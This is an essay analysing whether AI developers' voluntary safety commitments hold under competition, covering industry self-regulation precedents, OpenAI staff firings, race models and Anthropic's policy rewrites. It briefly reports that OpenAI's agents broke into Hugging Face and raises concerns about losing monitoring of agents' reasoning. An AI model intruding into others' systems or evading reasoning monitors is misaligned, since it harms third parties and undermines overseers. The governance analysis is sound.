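It isn't clear why certification did so little. Perhaps auditors can confirm that a company's management system is well run even if no one required the system to cut pollution. That would be an example of Bromley and Powell's second kind of decoupling, and it suggests that evaluators alone may not make AI companies' promises effective.

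American nuclear power is the more hopeful comparison. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Unlike Responsible Care, the institute had the backing of a federal regulator. It twice shared its own assessment with the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute also had fewer companies to coordinate, and regulation limited how much they competed. AI also has few leading companies, but they compete fiercely.

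Regulators also mattered when American factories committed to police their own compliance with environmental law. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and found that facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment, which suggests that some managers meant what they said. Facilities with poor compliance records, where the public most needed the commitments to work, were less likely to follow through.

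Without that kind of attention, a company can quietly drop a promise. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang et al., 2025) examined what became of corporate climate targets that expired in 2020. Of 1,041 companies with such targets, 88 missed them and another 320 let them disappear without reporting an outcome. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and the study found no significant stock market reaction. Yet companies had received better press and higher environmental scores when they announced the targets. If safety pledges work the same way, a developer gets most of the benefit when it publishes its framework.

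About 60% of the companies did meet their targets, though some of them may have been on course to do so anyway.

Broad statements of values are even harder to believe. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for the heads of large American companies, published a statement in which chief executives committed to serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* that the signatories' companies broke environmental and labor laws more often than others in their industries and paid more in penalties. Anyone who took the signature as a sign of good conduct would have been misled, much as with Responsible Care, though this doesn't mean that signing made the companies behave worse.

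The pledges with the best records were made where a regulator could find out what a company was doing and punish it. Public data helped researchers discover that Responsible Care wasn't working, but the data alone didn't make its members improve faster during the years studied. Outside certification doesn't seem to have been enough either. With so few cases and no random assignment of pledges, this evidence can't show that a regulator is indispensable. But it does make it hard to be optimistic about a promise when the company making it sets the target, measures the result and faces no penalty for missing it.

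### Employees and boards as a substitute for conscience

AI companies' promises might be stronger than chemical companies' because AI companies depend on a small number of researchers whom rivals would be glad to hire. Some of those researchers chose their employer partly because of what it said about safety. A developer that breaks a promise could therefore lose people it can't easily replace, even if no regulator notices.

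OpenAI has already lost staff in this way. Eight people known for their concerns about safety had recently left by May 2024, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. One was Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In a post reproduced in Instapundit's *Skynet Smiles*, Leike wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research. He left after a long disagreement with its leadership over priorities, complaining that his team struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who also left, said he had given up equity so that he could criticize the company.

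These departures drew public attention to the gap between what OpenAI had said and what its staff saw. OpenAI still closed the team that week, saying it would integrate the group into its wider research. An employee can also carry out a threat to quit only once. Afterward the company has one fewer person who would object to the next decision, and if the most worried people leave first, those who remain will on average be easier to persuade.

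Staff can have far more influence when nearly all of them act together, but they may not use it to push for caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive after concluding, according to later reporting, that he had misled its members. About 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign, and he returned. Transformer notes that Leike, Kokotajlo and two other safety-minded employees who later left appear not to have signed, although Leike did call on the board to resign.

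The episode also shows how weak a board's formal powers may be in practice. The power to dismiss the chief executive is about as strong as an internal check can be, but the directors couldn't use it against one whom almost the whole staff wanted to keep. Directors also depend on others to tell them when something has gone wrong. An investigation later cleared the way for Altman to rejoin the board, but the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

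In July 2026, staff across the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to pace the development of AI. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at the leading developers (post quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

If Wang's guess is about right, the signatories could seriously harm their employers by leaving together, especially if many of them are senior researchers. But the letter didn't commit them to leave or to refuse any work, and roughly nine in ten of their colleagues didn't sign. They also asked the government to slow the whole industry down, which they would have had less reason to do if they had trusted their own companies' promises to hold under competition.

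### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who stay can still warn the board or an outside evaluator when they think a company is about to break a promise. OpenAI's framework lets them report suspected violations, and in September 2026 Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. Whether employees use these channels depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, in a dispute over how they had handled information.

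OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. Early reports said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization. According to thezvi, OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond this, but didn't say publicly what else they had done.

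The researchers say that OpenAI used the policy as a pretext. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for spending months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

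Balesni gave a similar account. He said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied having shared any and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns to the three researchers in writing. In their joint letter, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said they were not the first people to leave OpenAI under suspicious circumstances.

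The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that holds dangerous models has good reasons to control what its employees share outside it, and it may have legal or ethical reasons not to describe an employee's misconduct in public. OpenAI had also tolerated much open dissent. Shortly before he lost his job, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But OpenAI has given no example of what the researchers shared or what harm it did. There was a similar dispute in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board.

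In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to honor its promise on outside evaluators, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and protect open discussion between its own researchers and those elsewhere. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. thezvi gives this little weight, because OpenAI would have said the same whether or not it meant it, and argues that only a step that required OpenAI to give something up could reassure the remaining staff.

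Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, its employees now have a reason to be careful around evaluators. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and he says he still doesn't know which conversation led to him losing that job. A colleague who takes over the role could reasonably decide to answer only the questions METR asks and volunteer nothing. Evaluators who depend on staff to point out what is missing from the official records would then learn less, even if OpenAI hadn't withdrawn any access. The researchers' letter also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Such rules would take OpenAI little effort and would let staff know in advance what they could safely say.

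## When it pays to keep a promise while rivals race

Written rules on talking to evaluators would make it easier to catch a developer breaking a promise. Whether that changes the developer's decision depends on how much getting caught would hurt it compared with waiting, and on whether it has an easier option. Economists and AI researchers study these incentives with simplified mathematical models of a race. The models help show which assumptions lead to recklessness and which let rivals hold back, though they can't predict what OpenAI or Anthropic will do next month.

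### Why close races are dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later papers still cite. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

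A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the capability gap. The leader has to choose a safety level low enough that this isn't worth doing, and that level equals the gap divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If its lead is only 0.1, the chance is 90%.

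Extra rivals usually make things worse too. When a team cuts its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win, but the added risk of causing a disaster matters only if it does win. In a field of five equally matched teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so recklessness looks cheaper to each of them than it would in a field of two. With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

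| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

An exception arises when each team knows only its own capability. If capability matters enough compared with risk-taking, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

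Teams that know more about one another are generally more dangerous in this model, which seems to count against having evaluators reveal how advanced a company's models are. But the teams choose their level of safety once and can't react afterward. They can learn that a rival is close behind, but not that it has slowed down. A promise can't do much in this model either, because a team that kept a promise of complete safety would often lose.

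*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. A team that expected to suffer more from its own disaster than from a rival's would have more reason to be careful.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities. Once the market in the model is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same total resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed.

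*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of a large disaster need not scare every firm into slowing down. A firm that waits gives up the advantage of being first and can still suffer the disaster if its rival causes it. If waiting wouldn't make the disaster less likely, the size of the disaster gives the firm no reason to wait.

### What lets rivals hold back

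Waiting makes more sense if it leads a rival to wait too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out when a developer should expect that. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They consider two developers that each either develop AI responsibly or don't, and conclude that a developer is more likely to cooperate when:

- it is more confident that the other will cooperate
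- both would gain more from cooperating
- it would lose less if the other let it down
- it would gain less by letting the other down
- both would lose more if neither cooperated.

The payoffs determine how much a developer needs to trust its rival. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two developers each get 4 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 3 and the careful one gets 0. Being careful then has the higher expected payoff only if the other developer is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If a fine cut the payoff for rushing past a careful rival from 3 to 2, that threshold would fall to one half.

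If rushing past a careful rival paid more than 4, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would help.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, which is slower than a firm's top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

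If the risk is low enough, the firms won't pace themselves to match safety research. If it is high enough, racing no matter what stops making sense, because even a brief slowdown gains a firm more than it loses. In between, firms might either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, two firms that start level would value pacing together at 0.40 and racing together at 0.34, per unit of current profit. But a firm with a small lead that slows down alone, lets its rival catch up and then races again gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing throughout. So although both firms would rather pace together, neither gains by slowing down first if its rival will race regardless.

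The threat of a renewed race can keep the firms pacing. Each firm keeps to the safe speed as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race forever. This works only if each firm quickly notices when the other speeds up. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a lasting lead before its rival responds, and in the middle range of risk, a long enough delay in detection makes pacing collapse. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. The evaluators would have to share their findings outside the company, since a confidential report to its board wouldn't inform its rival.

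Evaluators make less difference outside that middle range. In the model, no amount of transparency produces pacing when the risk is too low, and pacing can survive any delay when the risk is high enough. Pacing can also fail if the leader is already far ahead of safety research, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. The model may make coordination look easier than it is, because it has only two firms and assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever they do.

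### Promises backed by punishment

None of these models has developers sign a pledge. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a pledge to a race between two developers that lasts about 100 rounds. Taking precautions reduces a developer's payoff each round and slows it down. A developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. In this evolutionary model, higher-earning strategies spread because others copy them.

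With these speeds, carelessness spreads when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, even though the developers would do better overall if all were careful. Above that range, carefulness spreads without any help. Below it, the developers do better overall if all are careless, but the model leaves out harm to the public, who would probably object to a one-in-three chance of disaster.

Before each race, the developers can promise to be careful, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer that refuses to promise faces no punishment. If a developer promises and then cuts corners, the other developer can slow it down, at some disadvantage to itself, or an outside institution can.

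When punishment slows the cheater a lot and the punisher only a little, the most successful strategy in the lower part of the 33–78% range is to promise, keep the promise if the other developer makes it too, and punish cheating. Developers using this strategy also cut corners against a developer that refuses to promise, so refusing brings no advantage. But when punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheater, developers that promise and then cut corners can survive.

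Han and colleagues compare punishing only broken promises with punishing every careless developer, whether or not it promised anything. In their model, punishing only broken promises produced more safety in much of the dangerous range and left careless developers alone where carelessness was beneficial.

The result is encouraging for voluntary commitments, but it depends on somebody being able to punish cheaters effectively. It isn't obvious how one AI company could slow another down, though Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheater's public reputation might work. The model also follows a population of 100 that learn by imitation, whereas AI has only a few leading developers. And those with the power to punish may not use it, as happened with Responsible Care.

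### Keep, break or rewrite

The race models mostly leave out the option to change the promise. Consider a developer whose new model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework before the safeguards are ready. It has three options:

- Keep the promise. This costs G, the gain it gives up by waiting.
- Break the promise. This costs q × L, the chance of getting caught times the loss if that happens.
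- Rewrite the promise first. This costs V, which might include bad press and the departure of some staff.

The developer picks whichever option costs least. The numbers below are invented and are in billions of dollars. At first, G is 2, q is 0.5, L is 3 and V is 1.

| Situation | Keep (G) | Break (q × L) | Rewrite (V) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | Rewrite |
| An observer raises q to 0.9 | 2 | 2.7 | 1 | Rewrite |
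| V also rises to 2.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.5 | Keep |
| A rival's launch then raises G to 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | Rewrite |

The observer makes cheating much riskier but doesn't change the decision, because the developer was going to publish a new policy and comply with it rather than cheat on the old one. An observer who only checks whether the developer follows its current policy would find nothing wrong.

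Making the promise harder to rewrite isn't enough either. If V rose to 2.5 while q stayed at 0.5, the developer would lose 1.5 by breaking the promise and 2 by waiting, so it would launch quietly and hope nobody noticed. In this example, the developer waits only if the observer is present and the promise is harder to rewrite, and even then a rival's launch can change its decision.

A developer might also interpret the promise loosely, for example by deciding that half-finished safeguards are sufficient. In the calculation, this is equivalent to an easy rewrite, so a vague promise has a low V even if the company never changes the wording.

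### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and remains free to do anything afterward. If V is zero, a promise to wait is cheap talk. A developer that intends to launch can make the same promise as one that intends to wait, so rivals can't use the promise to tell the two apart.

A costly signal is an action a developer would take only if it meant what it said. For example, a developer could deposit $2.5 billion with a third party and forfeit the money if it launched without the safeguards or weakened its policy. A developer that expected waiting to cost $2 billion would wait and get its deposit back. One that expected waiting to cost $6 billion would launch and lose the deposit, so it would agree to make the deposit only if the good publicity were worth more than $2.5 billion. A developer's willingness to make the deposit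 would therefore give rivals some evidence that it would keep its promise.

Spending a lot on safety sends this kind of signal about a developer's intentions only if a less sincere company would have found the expense a bad deal. A developer that would launch regardless might still pay for research that makes its models more reliable, because customers want reliable models.

A non-binding public statement can still help when each developer wants to wait if the other does. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a statement could help two firms wait rather than race, because neither would want to break its word if it believed the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, the statement would have no effect, since each firm would want to race even if it knew the other would wait. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases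 risk, makes opponents more likely to race, and may have smaller benefits than it seems to, so it isn't in the racer's own interest. If that is right, public statements could do more good than skeptics expect.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

An unconditional promise to wait is the hardest to keep, because it still applies when a rival launches and G jumps. A conditional promise ("we will wait if our rivals do") lapses in that case, so it is easier to keep but stops restraining the developer when competition is fiercest. The competitor clauses in some safety frameworks work similarly, making the promise easier to loosen once a rival has moved.

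A conditional promise also depends on who decides whether the condition has been met. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. If OpenAI alone judges which projects are safety-conscious and how close they are, it can avoid the obligation without changing the promise's wording.

Two conditional promises can also leave both sides waiting for the other to act. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

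*Racing to Ruin* models a race between two firms that can each stop permanently but learn only after a delay that the other has stopped. Each would prefer to stop second, because the first to stop falls behind until its rival notices. Both may race until a disaster happens if the delay is too long, or if each thinks the other is likely to be the kind of firm that never stops. A shorter delay usually helps, but when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped. This can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened.

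A matched promise, in which rivals commit at the same time to wait under the same conditions, is meant to solve this. In the worked example, it mainly lowers G. Suppose that waiting costs the developer $3.5 billion if its rival launches but only $1.5 billion if the rival also waits, while rewriting the promise still costs $2.5 billion and breaking it $2.7 billion. If the developer is certain that its rival will wait, it keeps its promise. If it thinks there is only a 40% chance of that, waiting has an expected cost of $2.7 billion, so it rewrites the promise instead. It keeps the promise only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to wait.

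Verification can give the developer that confidence. A rival's public statement won't do much if the rival could revise it without consequence or secretly keep training. An evaluator inside the rival could confirm that it has slowed down, provided the developer learns of the finding. An evaluator might therefore influence a competitor's decision even without changing the decision of the company it is evaluating. This is a good argument for placing evaluators in several companies at once, even if each company would have ignored its own.

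Some reasons to race remain even when rivals match a developer's promise. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: firms care less about the distant future, they don't bear all the risk they create, and they compete with one another for position. Matching mostly reduces the competition for position. An impatient developer that would bear little of the harm from a disaster might want to launch early even if it had no rivals.

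### What the calculation leaves out

The worked example treats the developer as if it cared only about money. Askell and colleagues think this assumption is unrealistic for AI companies and use it as a kind of worst case. They also warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. If the developer's leaders would pay $1.2 billion to avoid the risk of launching early, the cost of waiting after the rival's launch falls from $3.5 billion to $2.3 billion, and they keep the promise after all. But concern about harm adds to G if the leaders think waiting would let a more reckless rival launch first.

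The example also covers only one decision, although the same few companies will face each other many times. If a developer breaks its word today, rivals may not cooperate with it next year, so L should include the value of that lost cooperation. Askell and colleagues argue that one-off games like this one make cooperation look harder than it is. But they note that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single decision, since a developer with an overwhelming lead would have little reason to fear retaliation.

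Even in a long race, the benefit of playing unsafe comes before the harm. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a developer facing a safe rival earns 2.4 in a round by playing unsafe and 1.0 by playing safe. Against an unsafe rival, the payoffs are 2.0 and 0.6. The only downside of playing unsafe is a risk that builds up over the race. An executive who expects to leave before that risk builds up could rationally ignore it, even if the company as a whole shouldn't.

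Finally, the developer in the example knows what it will lose by waiting. A real developer may not know whether it is ahead, because rivals don't release everything they have built. It might break a promise because it fears a competitor that is actually a year behind, or keep one because it wrongly thinks it has time to spare. Better information would prevent both mistakes, but it could also reveal that the race is very close, which is when the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take the biggest risks.

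## How developers rewrite commitments when rivals advance

In the worked example, a developer often lost less by rewriting its promise than by keeping or breaking it. The best-documented real case is Anthropic's promise to pause, which it made in September 2023 and withdrew in February 2026. Anthropic keeps the old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online with a dated explanation of each change, so outsiders can compare them clause by clause.

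### The 2023 promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training such a model, and not to release one until experts had tried hard to misuse it and failed.

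Under the pause rule, Anthropic would test a model every time its "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Anthropic intended the tests to trigger early, while effective compute could still grow about sixfold before the model became dangerous. If a model triggered them before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the tests had been too cautious, it could resume training after writing better ones and updating the policy. Otherwise it had to wait until the security measures were ready.

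Anthropic expected that a pause could be expensive and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one. It also called the level 3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints".

Anthropic also left itself very little room to cite its rivals as a reason for loosening its restrictions. It wrote in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. The exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but it would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as it could.

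### How the promise loosened before 2026

GovAI traces the broader exception for competitors to the second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024. In the May 2025 text, the exception applied if any leading developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, so it might lower its safeguards. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

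In 2023, only something like a rogue state could justify loosening the rules, but from October 2024 an ordinary competitor could be enough. The promise to pause therefore already depended on rivals 16 months before it was dropped, though this condition appeared only in the footnotes.

Anthropic also relaxed some of its testing rules. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The new version of its policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because Anthropic said the short deadline led to rushed work. Anthropic also admitted that one set of tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and the new version dropped the margin because nobody could yet measure it with confidence. Both explanations are reasonable, but in both cases Anthropic relaxed a rule it had failed to meet.

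In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't come neatly grouped in levels, and it described some higher thresholds in the same revision. Two months later it activated its level 3 protections for the first time, after narrowing the security standard they had to meet. The safeguards for level 4 stayed largely undefined, so nobody could check how far Anthropic was from having them.

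### What version 3.0 removed and added

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

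Anthropic has turned some of its former requirements into recommendations, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. It still promises that models that could help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon will have protections at least as strong as its existing level 3 protections. According to GovAI, Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in use.

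Version 3.0 also removed the threshold for a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to show in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed it.

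The old rule probably wouldn't have stopped a launch, though the timing looks bad. It required only a written case and level 3 security. Anthropic already had that security and had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Crossing the threshold would have brought more scrutiny but no obvious delay.

In place of the pause promise, Anthropic added three things.

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains the self-graded goals mentioned earlier. Anthropic aims not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it.
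- Risk Reports, due every three to six months. They cover released models and the riskier models that Anthropic uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.
- External review of Risk Reports by experts with no financial interest in Anthropic, who can publish their disagreements. The policy requires a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

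The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy day to day, can normally approve a Risk Report themselves. But if Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, it needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it also consults on changes to the policy. This requirement makes it harder to use competition as an excuse, at least inside the company.

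### What Anthropic promises if rivals are close

In an appendix to Version 3.0, Anthropic makes three promises about competitors. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is being careful, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

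The table compares the old and new rules for a highly capable model whose safeguards aren't ready.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Wait, or use stopgaps that are just as safe | Delay while the lead lasts |
| Every close rival is careful | Wait, or use stopgaps that are just as safe | Delay until at least as careful as they are |
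| One close rival is careless | Wait, unless Anthropic chooses to lower the requirement | No promise to delay |

Competitive pressure is most likely to produce the situation in the last row. A single careless rival releases Anthropic from its promise to match the others, even if the rest are careful. The first promise may also rarely apply if the leading American companies are usually only months apart.

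Anthropic's new policy also reverses the effect of uncertainty about rivals. The old policy required Anthropic to wait unless it decided that a rival's behavior justified an exception, whereas the new one requires a delay only if Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals, which it concedes it will often lack. If evaluators inside other companies shared their findings with Anthropic, it could therefore have to delay when it would otherwise be free to proceed.

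The promises to delay also cover fewer dangers than they seem to. "Highly capable" refers only to a model's ability to automate AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon would not trigger the delay promises unless it also crossed that research threshold, though Anthropic would still have to apply protections at least as strong as those at its level 3.

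### Four more revisions by July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months, and the revisions pulled in different directions.

Version 3.1, in April, made clear that Anthropic may pause even if no rule requires it to. The appendix now says that in other cases Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This wording expresses an attitude but adds no obligation.

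Version 3.2, which followed later that month, strengthened outside oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, where previously it only had to consult the trust.

In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The new text is stricter about damage, covering harm comparable to that of COVID-19, while the February text covered only harm far beyond it. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to help a team significantly. It is hard to say whether a real model would cross the old or the new threshold first.

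Version 3.4, from July, requires Anthropic to disclose, at least in general terms, every redaction in a public Risk Report. But it lets the company restrict the full report to as few as 200 employees. Other cleared staff, who would previously have received the full report, get a lightly redacted version, so fewer people can check whether the company has left out something important.

The most consequential changes may be to the research threshold, which Anthropic revised in both April and July. Models cross it if they double the overall rate of AI progress or can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In Anthropic's example of doubling, AI systems normally become nine times more advanced each year, measured by effective compute. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

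The July version excludes cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing, which some readers might have counted. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of three a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at nine. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since two years at a factor of three would also give nine, but progress is no faster than before, so the model does not cross the threshold. Anthropic excludes this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress.

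That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but the same threshold also determines when Anthropic owes the public an external review and when its promises to delay apply. A narrower definition postpones both, and Anthropic writes the definition and decides whether a model meets it.

### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argues more fully that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful will lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This could well be true, because one firm's pause may achieve little if its rivals don't respond, as in the race models.

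But every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and probably most do. Anthropic had already considered the excuse of rivals' models in the 2023 footnote and rejected it. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected a pause to become harmful, so nobody learned what a pause would have done.

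Anthropic (2026) adds that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time the trials finish.

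Ambiguity about whether a model is dangerous is a good argument for better evidence but a weaker one for dropping the pause. Anthropic's old policy already dealt with ambiguity by requiring the company to treat a model as dangerous if it couldn't show otherwise. Ambiguity did make the rule more burdensome, because it applied to models that might have been harmless, and made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to follow.

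Anthropic's third reason is that a single company may be unable to build the safeguards for the most dangerous models. The company cites a RAND report that found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would provide such help by the time it was needed, but American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

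If that is right, the old rule could have meant stopping indefinitely. That is a serious drawback, but it doesn't show that the rule was a mistake. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that higher levels might need research breakthroughs, and had promised to pause until the safeguards existed. It could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safeguards weakly, a retreat that outsiders would have found much harder to spot. It deserves some credit for refusing to do so.

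Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and also wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments. GovAI links to his long defence of the change and describes a further argument for it. According to this argument, the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive to be misleadingly reassuring, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a pause or very expensive safeguards.

The best argument for the rewrite is probably that a Risk Report lets Anthropic admit that a danger is high without having to stop, which should make it easier to be honest. But it also makes it easier to go ahead with a dangerous model. And version 3.0 keeps some of the incentive to understate a model's capabilities, because declaring a model highly capable can still bring a compulsory review or a delay.

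### Was it ever a promise?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cited earlier as thezvi, counters that a promise dropped when it becomes hard to keep was never a promise. Whether this criticism is fair depends partly on what Anthropic said in 2023.

The original text allowed Anthropic to amend the policy with its board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as it published the change before putting it into effect. Anthropic also warned that the document would change as it learned more. Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to have broken its promise by rewriting the policy.

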